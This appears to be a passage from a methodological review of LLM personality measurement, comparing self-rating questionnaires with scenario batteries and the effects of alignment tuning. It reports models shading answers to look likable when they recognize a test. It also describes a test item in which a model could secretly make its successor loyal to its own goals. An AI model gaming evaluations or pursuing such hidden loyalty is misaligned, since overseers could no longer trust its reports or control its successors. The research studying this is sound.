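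Those figures may be mislabeled. With so many splits, the eight models' average agreeableness score could be at most 72, and only if nearly every description leaned toward the agreeable side. Their actual average is about 70. The figures fit openness much better. If each model chose at random at its own average rate for openness, about 50 percent of the descriptions would split two to three. Whichever trait the figures describe, a model's choice in one situation is a poor predictor of its choice in another situation written from the same description.

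Two of GPT-4's answers show why the two kinds of test disagree. In one agreeableness item, a user expects to get emotional at a play and is going with a reserved friend, Kyeria. GPT-4 recommended warning Kyeria, who would "need to deal with it", and TRAIT counts this answer as disagreeable. GPT-4 chose the agreeable option in the other four situations for the same description, such as holding the hands of an anxious person who asked for comfort.

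In one TRAIT item on conscientiousness, a colleague, Nelida, has been unusually quiet. GPT-4 chose to ask her casually over coffee whether everything was okay, which TRAIT scores as low conscientiousness. The options it scores as high were to schedule a formal meeting, or to document the observations and refer her to human resources. Most people would probably find GPT-4's choice more considerate, and the choice doesn't indicate whether GPT-4 is careful in its own work.

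The effect of individual situations on scores depends on the length of the battery. TRAIT has a thousand situations for each trait, so their peculiarities average out, but a bias that most of them share remains. If caution is usually the better advice, for example, every sensible model will score low on extraversion. Situations are therefore a good explanation for differences in the level of scores. In a battery as short as Contreras's, with five scenarios for each dimension, they can also change the ranking of models, because models may differ in how they handle one particular request.

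Asking for advice adds a further complication, because a good adviser considers what suits the user. Two models could describe themselves very differently and still give Nelida the same advice. This would bring scenario scores closer together and weaken their relation to the self-ratings. But it can't fully explain the disagreement. Contreras's scenarios asked what the model itself would do, and Taubenfeld and colleagues had models rate statements about their own advice, yet the two kinds of score still disagreed in both studies. Taubenfeld and colleagues found this even though they left the scenarios on which people agree out of their main comparison.

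### Scenario scores can be distorted too

Popa and colleagues found that scenario scores also change when a model has a reason to look good or bad. So when the two kinds of test disagree, the scenario test isn't necessarily the one to trust, even though it looks more like behavior. The researchers gave seven models TRAIT's Dark Triad items after one of several introductions. Two of these were meant to encourage good behavior without telling the model how to answer. In one, the model was applying to work at a psychological treatment center, and in the other, a court was assessing its readiness to return to society.

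Most models gave fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic answers after these introductions than in the baseline condition, especially after the job introduction. Psychopathy scores fell in all seven models after the job introduction, though some were already near the minimum. After the court case introduction, they rose for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3.

Two other introductions made dark traits potentially useful. One described a leadership job that involved decisions harmful to employees, and the other described a forensic assessment in which signs of impairment could lead to treatment instead of punishment. Machiavellianism and narcissism scores mostly rose with the job introduction, but the results for the forensic assessment were mixed. The changes were far larger when the prompt explicitly told the models to appear ruthless.

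The paper's measure of consistency can make small changes look dramatic. If *a* items change from low to high and *b* change from high to low, it works out as

Q = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1)

Q excludes items whose answers don't change. Suppose 12 of a thousand answers change, all from high to low. Q is then −.92, close to its minimum of −1, although the trait score has fallen by only 1.2 percentage points. The change in percentage points better indicates how much a score would mislead someone.

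Refusals can also return. When GPT-4.1 was explicitly told to look bad, between 37 and 61 percent of its answers were omitted or filtered in some conditions, most of all in the forensic assessment. A score based on the remaining answers has the same problem as a score from a partly answered questionnaire.

A model that expects to work with psychiatric patients may have good reason to recommend gentler actions, so a change in its score isn't necessarily a distortion. But the results show that a scenario score is specific to the prompt used to collect it. Popa and colleagues didn't give the models a rating questionnaire with the same introductions, so it remains unclear which format the introductions influence more. If they shift the two scores by different amounts, a scenario battery and a questionnaire could disagree simply because one had a more formal introduction.

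### Separating the explanations

The table sets out what each explanation predicts for tests in which no prompt assigns a personality.

| Explanation | Effect on trait levels | Effect on the model ranking | Where the disagreement should be greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response bias | small on average, since it goes both ways | large | scales with few reversed statements |
| Desirable answers to recognizable statements | large | smaller, from unequal shifts | long questionnaires shown all at once |
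| Claims about feelings | depends on how many models avoid them | large | neuroticism and similar traits |
| Pull of the situations | large | small in long batteries | traits for which one option is usually wiser |

No single explanation fits all the evidence. The gap in extraversion levels is best explained by the situations and, to a lesser extent, by desirable answers. Response bias is the most likely explanation for the differences in ranking on the SD-3 and on openness. The near-zero correlation in Contreras's study is harder to explain, because its statements were fairly balanced and didn't ask about feelings. Small real differences between the models and the use of only five scenarios per dimension may together be enough to explain it.

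An experiment could separate these causes by turning a rating item into an advice item one step at a time. For extraversion, the versions might look like this:

| Version | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Rating | rates "is outgoing, sociable" from 1 to 5 |
| Bare choice | chooses whether "outgoing" or "reserved" describes it better |
| Own action | says whether it would chat with a user who makes small talk or go straight to the task |
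| Advice | tells a user at a conference whether to approach strangers or wait for an introduction |

Researchers would give all four versions to the same models, with many items for each trait and the option order reversed half the time. If the ranking changes between the rating and the bare choice, the rating scale is the cause. A change between the bare choice and the model's own action would suggest that the situations are the cause, and a change between its own action and its advice would suggest that the adviser's role is. Researchers can compare average levels across the three choice versions in the same way.

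Two additions would test the remaining explanations. One set of runs could see the ratings one at a time and another could see them twenty at a time, to measure the effect of recognizing the test. Statements about feelings could also be analyzed separately from statements about behavior, to show whether the disagreement comes mainly from claims about an inner life. If so, the first three versions should agree with each other on statements about feelings, and only the advice should differ.

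Comparing several correlations would take more models than the 50 or so that Contreras estimated were needed to confirm a single one. Each version would also need two separate sets of items, so that researchers could tell a real change in the ranking from noise. If the rating and the bare choice already ranked the models differently, researchers would have to change the questionnaire before better scenarios could make the two kinds of test agree.

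## What alignment tuning changes on each kind of test

To find out whether scenarios register effects of alignment tuning that self-ratings miss, researchers could give both tests to a base model and to the assistant its developers made from it. For each trait, they would then calculate

difference = (tuned − base scenario score) − (tuned − base self-rating)

with both scores on the 0–100 scale. Comparing changes removes any distortion that affects a model equally before and after tuning. Because points on the two scales aren't equivalent, the signs of the two changes matter more than their sizes. If tuning made a model's advice less outgoing and its self-description more outgoing, no conversion of the scales could reconcile the two tests.

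Nobody appears to have published a comparison of base and alignment-tuned models on both TRAIT and its source questionnaires. Song and colleagues came closest, with four pairs of base and tuned models, but they scored the probability of prewritten responses instead of a choice between actions. Most other evidence comes from studies that used only one of the two formats.

### TRAIT scores of base and tuned models

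Lee and colleagues compared four base models from 2023 and 2024 with their tuned versions. They report that tuning raised agreeableness by an average of 12.9 points and conscientiousness by 14.9, and lowered extraversion by 14.8, openness by 7.7 and neuroticism by 4.5. The dark traits fell most, with psychopathy down 26.3 points, narcissism 23.0 and Machiavellianism 20.0.

The paper also reports each model's scores under three prompt templates. When averaged over the templates, the changes are smaller for most traits, and neuroticism rises instead of falling.

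| Base model | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −8.8 | −7.9 | +23.0 | +5.0 | −26.7 |
| Mistral 7B | −21.3 | −9.6 | −1.4 | +17.4 | −5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −17.2 | −13.8 | +5.1 | +14.1 | −6.3 |
| OLMo 7B | +5.4 | −11.6 | +11.0 | −7.0 | −20.9 |
| Average | −10.5 | −10.7 | +9.4 | +7.4 | −14.7 |
| Average in the paper | −7.7 | −14.8 | +12.9 | −4.5 | −26.3 |

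The paper's figure of −4.5 for neuroticism can't be reproduced from the scores it reports for these models under any of the three templates. The Mistral comparison is also imprecise, because the tuned model has a later version number than the base model. Mistral-7B-SFT, another tuned version, changes in the same directions but by less (−6.0 for openness, −6.0 for extraversion and +4.9 for neuroticism).

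The large drops in psychopathy come from Llama 2 and OLMo. Before tuning, these models chose the psychopathic option in 48 and 60 percent of situations, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. OLMo's base model scored between about 40 and 60 on all eight traits. This suggests that its choices had little to do with the traits, although they weren't pure guesses, which on a thousand items would nearly always produce a score within about 3 points of 50. Once tuning teaches such a model to answer multiple-choice questions sensibly, its psychopathy score will drop steeply, even if the training didn't address callousness.

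The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B could already use the format. They chose the conscientious option more than 85 percent of the time and the psychopathic one 12 and 17 percent of the time. Tuning barely changed their agreeableness scores and lowered their psychopathy scores by 5 or 6 points. It changed openness, extraversion and neuroticism more.

Alignment tuning may have produced all three changes by making the models' advice more cautious. A model that recommends the proven plan, the quiet approach and preparation for the worst would score lower on openness and extraversion and higher on neuroticism, so one change in advice would appear on TRAIT as three separate changes in personality. To test this, raters could mark the more cautious options in each item. If caution is the cause, extraversion scores should not fall on items where the outgoing option is also the cautious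 one.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that even the base models could answer in that format. Their test has 4,174 situations, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

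The base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time on questions drawn from articles. After SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, it did so 34 percent of the time, though part of that drop comes from the prompt. For a second base model, about 1 percent of the training data was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. It started at 9 percent, and the same tuning raised its rate slightly when there was no system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the tuning data, whose safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxicity, and the test, which concerned deception and power-seeking.

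How much tuning changes a scenario score depends partly on the base model's score. A small change can mean that tuning has little effect, or that pretraining had already brought the score close to where tuning would move it.

### Supervised examples and preference data

Lee and colleagues also tracked Llama2-7B's scores through the two tuning stages that produced Tulu2-7B-SFT and Tulu2-7B-DPO. They report changes only for the first prompt template. The table adds the SFT changes for the other two templates, calculated from the scores printed in the paper.

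| Trait | SFT, template 1 | SFT, template 2 | SFT, template 3 | DPO, template 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −8.2 | −10.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | +10.8 | +9.4 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | −25.2 | −11.5 | +1.6 |
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +20.1 | +25.3 | +0.6 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | −0.6 | −24.0 | +2.7 |
| Machiavellianism | −35.4 | −26.7 | −21.2 | +0.6 |
| Narcissism | −37.7 | −29.3 | −29.7 | +0.2 |
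| Psychopathy | −49.8 | −32.4 | −24.0 | −1.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for nearly all of the change in scores, whichever template we use. But the size of its effect is much less certain than the published figures suggest. Psychopathy fell by 50 points with one template and by 24 with another, and the change in neuroticism ranges from almost nothing to 24 points. The results for conscientiousness and agreeableness vary much less between templates.

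The tuning data also matter. Tulu2-7B-SFT and Meta's own chat model start from the same Llama 2 base, but neuroticism, averaged over the templates, fell from 33.9 to 20.2 in Tulu2-7B-SFT and rose to 38.9 in Meta's model. A finding about how alignment tuning affects neuroticism can therefore depend on which tuned model the researcher tested.

Preference tuning can change scenario scores a good deal, although Lee and colleagues conclude from the Tulu models that it has only a marginal effect on personality. Their appendix includes a counterexample, Zephyr-7B-DPO, which was made by preference-tuning Mistral-7B-SFT. Neuroticism rose from 23.1 to 40.0 after the tuning, and it rose under every template, by 12, 18 and 21 points. Openness fell by about 8 points and agreeableness by about 6, while extraversion stayed at 35.

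Lee and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. They used T-Evaluator, their trait classifier, to label the data by trait and level, then calculated each trait's balance, which is the percentage of high examples minus the percentage of low ones. For preference data, they subtracted the balance of the rejected answers from that of the chosen answers. In Tulu's SFT data, the balance had the same sign as the change in score for seven of the eight traits. The exception was narcissism, whose score fell 38 points even though the data had slightly more high examples than low ones. In the DPO data, every balance was close to zero, which fits the small changes in score after DPO.

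Across base and tuned pairs, the average balance for a trait correlated .79 with the average change in its score. Lee and colleagues excluded openness from this calculation as an outlier. Including it lowers the correlation to about .19, based on the printed values. Openness had by far the most lopsided balance, at −6.65, yet its score fell by less than 8 points, while psychopathy had a balance of −1.40 and fell by 26.

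T-Evaluator does not separate traits well, which adds some uncertainty, but it is still plausible that training data shape the scores. Showing this would require training the same base model on several versions of the data that differ only in their balance.

### Self-ratings before and after tuning

*The Personality Illusion* gives the most detailed account of what tuning does to self-ratings. The researchers tested six base models and their tuned versions, all with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which measures self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every statement 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

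The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict from the six trait scores whether a set of answers came from a base model or a tuned one. Three traits helped to tell them apart, with tuned models scoring as more open (coefficient 1.48), more agreeable (0.74) and less neurotic (−1.20). Extraversion (−0.12, *p* = .74) and conscientiousness (−0.61, *p* = .09) were not significant predictors.

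These logistic coefficients measure how the odds that a model is tuned change with each trait score. For openness, the coefficient of 1.48 means that, among sets of answers with the same scores on the other five traits, one more standard deviation of openness multiplies those odds by e^1.48, or about 4.4. The paper reads the coefficients as sizes of change, for example that tuned models score about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, but the average change could be larger or smaller than that.

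This matters most for extraversion. If tuning raised extraversion along with openness and agreeableness, the regression could attribute most of the difference to those two traits and leave extraversion with a coefficient near zero. The correlations among the predictors were moderate, so this would probably hide only part of a change. Still, the result doesn't establish that self-rated extraversion stays the same. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.8 to 0.6, and it is based on only six pairs of models, no matter how many times each model answered.

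Tuning also made the answers less variable. The researchers report drops of 40 percent for the Big Five and 45 percent for self-regulation, although a figure caption gives 60 to 66 percent. The reduction was significant for every trait except agreeableness.

The traits also became more strongly correlated after alignment tuning. Among tuned models, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism. Among base models, it was reliably related only to conscientiousness and agreeableness. The researchers compare this change to how people's traits settle into a pattern as they mature. However, the same correlations would appear if models had learned to give the socially desirable answer to every statement.

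*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the statements in five Big Five questionnaires suit language models, then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92 between them. Tuned models scored systematically closer to the socially desirable end than base models did.

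Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores, which limits how far tuning can have shifted them. If half of the models were base models and tuning caused all the differences between models, the two groups would be 2 × √0.03, or about 0.35, standard deviations apart. Any other source of differences between models would make the gap smaller, although a less even split between base and tuned models would allow a somewhat larger one. A shift of this size can be systematic and still be small compared with the variation from other sources.

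### Whether the new self-ratings describe behavior

A model that describes itself more steadily and coherently after tuning might also describe itself more accurately. *The Personality Illusion* tested whether the self-ratings of 12 tuned models predict their behavior. Six were the small models from the first experiment, and six were larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks covered risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and two kinds of honesty. For each trait and task, the researchers used studies of people to decide whether higher self-ratings should go with more or less of the behavior.

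About 24 percent of the relations were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those had the expected direction, compared with 50 percent by chance. Agreeableness had the expected direction most often, in 62 percent of all cases, and neuroticism least often, in 45 percent. The larger models did somewhat better, with 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

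Psychologists expect agreeable people to give in to others more readily. Higher self-rated agreeableness did go with more sycophancy among the six larger models, but it went with less among the six smaller ones. Both results were significant, but they cancel out almost completely when the models are pooled, so the average hides them.

Kocielnik and colleagues' objection that broad traits rarely predict single tasks applies to these results. The experiment shows that tuned models' self-ratings predict their behavior poorly. It doesn't show whether the behavior changed along with the self-ratings during tuning, because only the tuned models were given the behavioral tasks.

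The third experiment used persona prompts to change self-ratings. The researchers told the 12 tuned models to be agreeable or to be good at regulating themselves, and worded each persona in three ways. They then tested how well different scores revealed whether a model had received the persona.

| Persona | Score used to detect it | Coefficients for the three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | self-rated agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
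| Agreeable | sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | self-rated self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | self-rated conscientiousness | 4.2 to 4.8 |
| Self-regulated | risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The persona was easy to identify from the self-ratings but hardly at all from behavior. The self-regulation persona changed conscientiousness even more than self-regulation. It also lowered agreeableness and openness, though self-regulation had correlated positively with both traits in the first experiment. One wording of the agreeable persona did affect behavior, producing a significant increase in sycophancy.

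When Lee and colleagues assigned GPT-4 a personality in a prompt, its TRAIT scores moved almost all the way, though prompting is not the same as training. So whether a change in self-description carries over to a second test depends heavily on the kind of response that test requires. A model can easily match a persona by choosing an option that plainly expresses a trait, but matching it is much harder when the model has to choose how many cards to turn over in a game.

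### Comparing the signs

The table sets the TRAIT changes, averaged over the templates, beside the self-rating results from *The Personality Illusion*.

| Trait | Scenario scores after tuning | Self-ratings after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | lower in 3 of 4 pairs (−10.5) | higher |
| Conscientiousness | higher on average (about +9), mostly because of OLMo | no reliable difference |
| Extraversion | lower in 4 of 4 pairs (−10.7) | no reliable difference |
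| Agreeableness | higher in 3 of 4 pairs (+9.4) | higher |
| Neuroticism | higher in 3 of 4 pairs (+7.4) | lower |

The dark traits are missing because none of these questionnaire studies gave base models the SD-3. Tuning lowers dark-trait scores on TRAIT more than it changes any other score on either kind of test, but there are no self-ratings to compare that drop with.

Extraversion looks like the critical case because the social desirability explanation makes a clear prediction about it. In *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, Salecha attributes models' flattering answers to preference tuning, the last stage of training. Since those answers included higher extraversion, tuning should raise self-rated extraversion while TRAIT scores fall. The evidence for this account is indirect. Salecha and colleagues found more of the bias in larger and newer models, which might simply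 be better at recognizing a personality test.

The questionnaire results are inconclusive. *The Personality Illusion* found no reliable difference in extraversion, possibly because of its regression. The study by Zierahn and colleagues fits the prediction better. If scores on four traits move almost together, and toward the desirable end, extraversion should rise too, unless it is the trait that doesn't move with the others. Tuning therefore lowers extraversion on TRAIT, but on questionnaires it probably raises it or leaves it about the same.

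Openness and neuroticism provide stronger evidence. Tuned models describe themselves more favorably than base models do, as more curious and calmer, but most of the tuned models on TRAIT recommend fewer adventurous actions and more anxious ones. Cautious advice could explain why the two kinds of test change in opposite directions, because a model can advise a user to prepare for the worst and still describe itself as emotionally stable. Neither a difference in scales nor a uniform tendency to look good could produce this pattern.

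However, the two studies tested mostly different models, and neuroticism scores on TRAIT depend on who did the tuning. A reversal within a single pair of models would be much better evidence.

### Four pairs in both formats

Song and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different models by testing base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Base models can't reliably write out a rating, so the researchers calculated the probability of each numbered answer and averaged over both orders of the scale. The tuned models received the same plain prompts as the base models. Scenario scoring was the same as in the rest of the study.

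Alignment tuning raised questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. Benevolence and universalism are values, measured on a six-point scale, and agreeableness is a trait from the BFI. In the scenario responses, the same three scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero.

Tuning did change the responses in other ways. The researchers compared the pattern of change across all ten values, using the same similarity measure as for the persona prompts, on which 0 means that two patterns are unrelated. The patterns in the responses had an average similarity of .78 from one pair of models to another. Tuning also changed the questionnaire scores in a recognizable way, but within a pair, that change had a similarity of only −.10 to the change in the responses.

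Some of tuning's effect on the responses may be stylistic. Tuned models write in a characteristic style, so they may have come to favor the same few responses for their wording rather than for the values they express. Response scores were also standardized within each model, so they can show that benevolence rose relative to other values but not that all values rose together.

Guessing can distort questionnaire comparisons between base and tuned models, because a base model may answer rating items almost at random. Suppose a base model's real tendency on a trait is 4.2 on a five-point scale, but it guesses 80 percent of the time. Random guesses average 3, so its score will be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 3.24. A tuned model with the same tendency that never guesses will score 4.2, and tuning will seem to have raised the trait by almost a point. Guessing can also hide a change. At the same guessing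 rate, a base model with a real tendency of 2.0 would score 2.8, so if tuning stopped the guessing and raised the tendency to 2.8, the score would stay the same.

*The Personality Illusion* reports that variability dropped after alignment tuning, as we would expect if the base models guessed more than the tuned ones. Serapio-García and colleagues found that a base model's answers to related statements barely agreed, which also suggests guessing.

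Song and colleagues' data allow a more direct check of whether the base models were guessing. If a model answers the values questionnaire at random, the value a statement belongs to should explain about 23 percent of the variation in its answers. It explained 49 to 50 percent for three of the four base models, so they weren't guessing, but only 19 percent for Gemma3-4B. Gemma3-4B also changed by far the most after tuning, by 2.22 points for benevolence and 2.14 for universalism, and much of this may be because it stopped guessing. The average rise is 0.88 points across all four pairs of base and tuned models, but about 0.60 across the other three. Guessing therefore inflates the effect of tuning on self-ratings but doesn't account for all of it.

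In a further experiment, the intended value explained 42 percent of the variation on the original values questionnaire in base models and 61 percent in tuned ones. When the researchers reworded the statements to make the values less obvious, the share stayed at 45 percent. Tuning seems to have made the models respond more strongly to recognizable value words, but with four pairs of models the evidence is suggestive at best (*p* = .06), and the BFI showed no consistent effect of this kind.

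Tuning also did not make the two formats agree more. The average correlation between the values' ranking in the questionnaire and their ranking in the responses was .32 before tuning and .34 after. For the Big Five it fell from .53 to .28, though with five traits and four pairs the drop could easily be due to chance.

Song and colleagues print score changes only for the three prosocial scores, so we can't tell whether self-rated extraversion rose. Existing data may give a first answer. Lee and colleagues gave TRAIT to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, and *The Personality Illusion* gave the BFI to the same pair and made its data public. Tuning lowered the model's openness and extraversion on TRAIT and raised its neuroticism, and the public data could be used to check whether its self-ratings moved the same way. Anyone making this comparison would first need to check that the base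 model's answers to direct and reversed statements point in opposite directions, since otherwise its self-rating is a poor measure of the trait.
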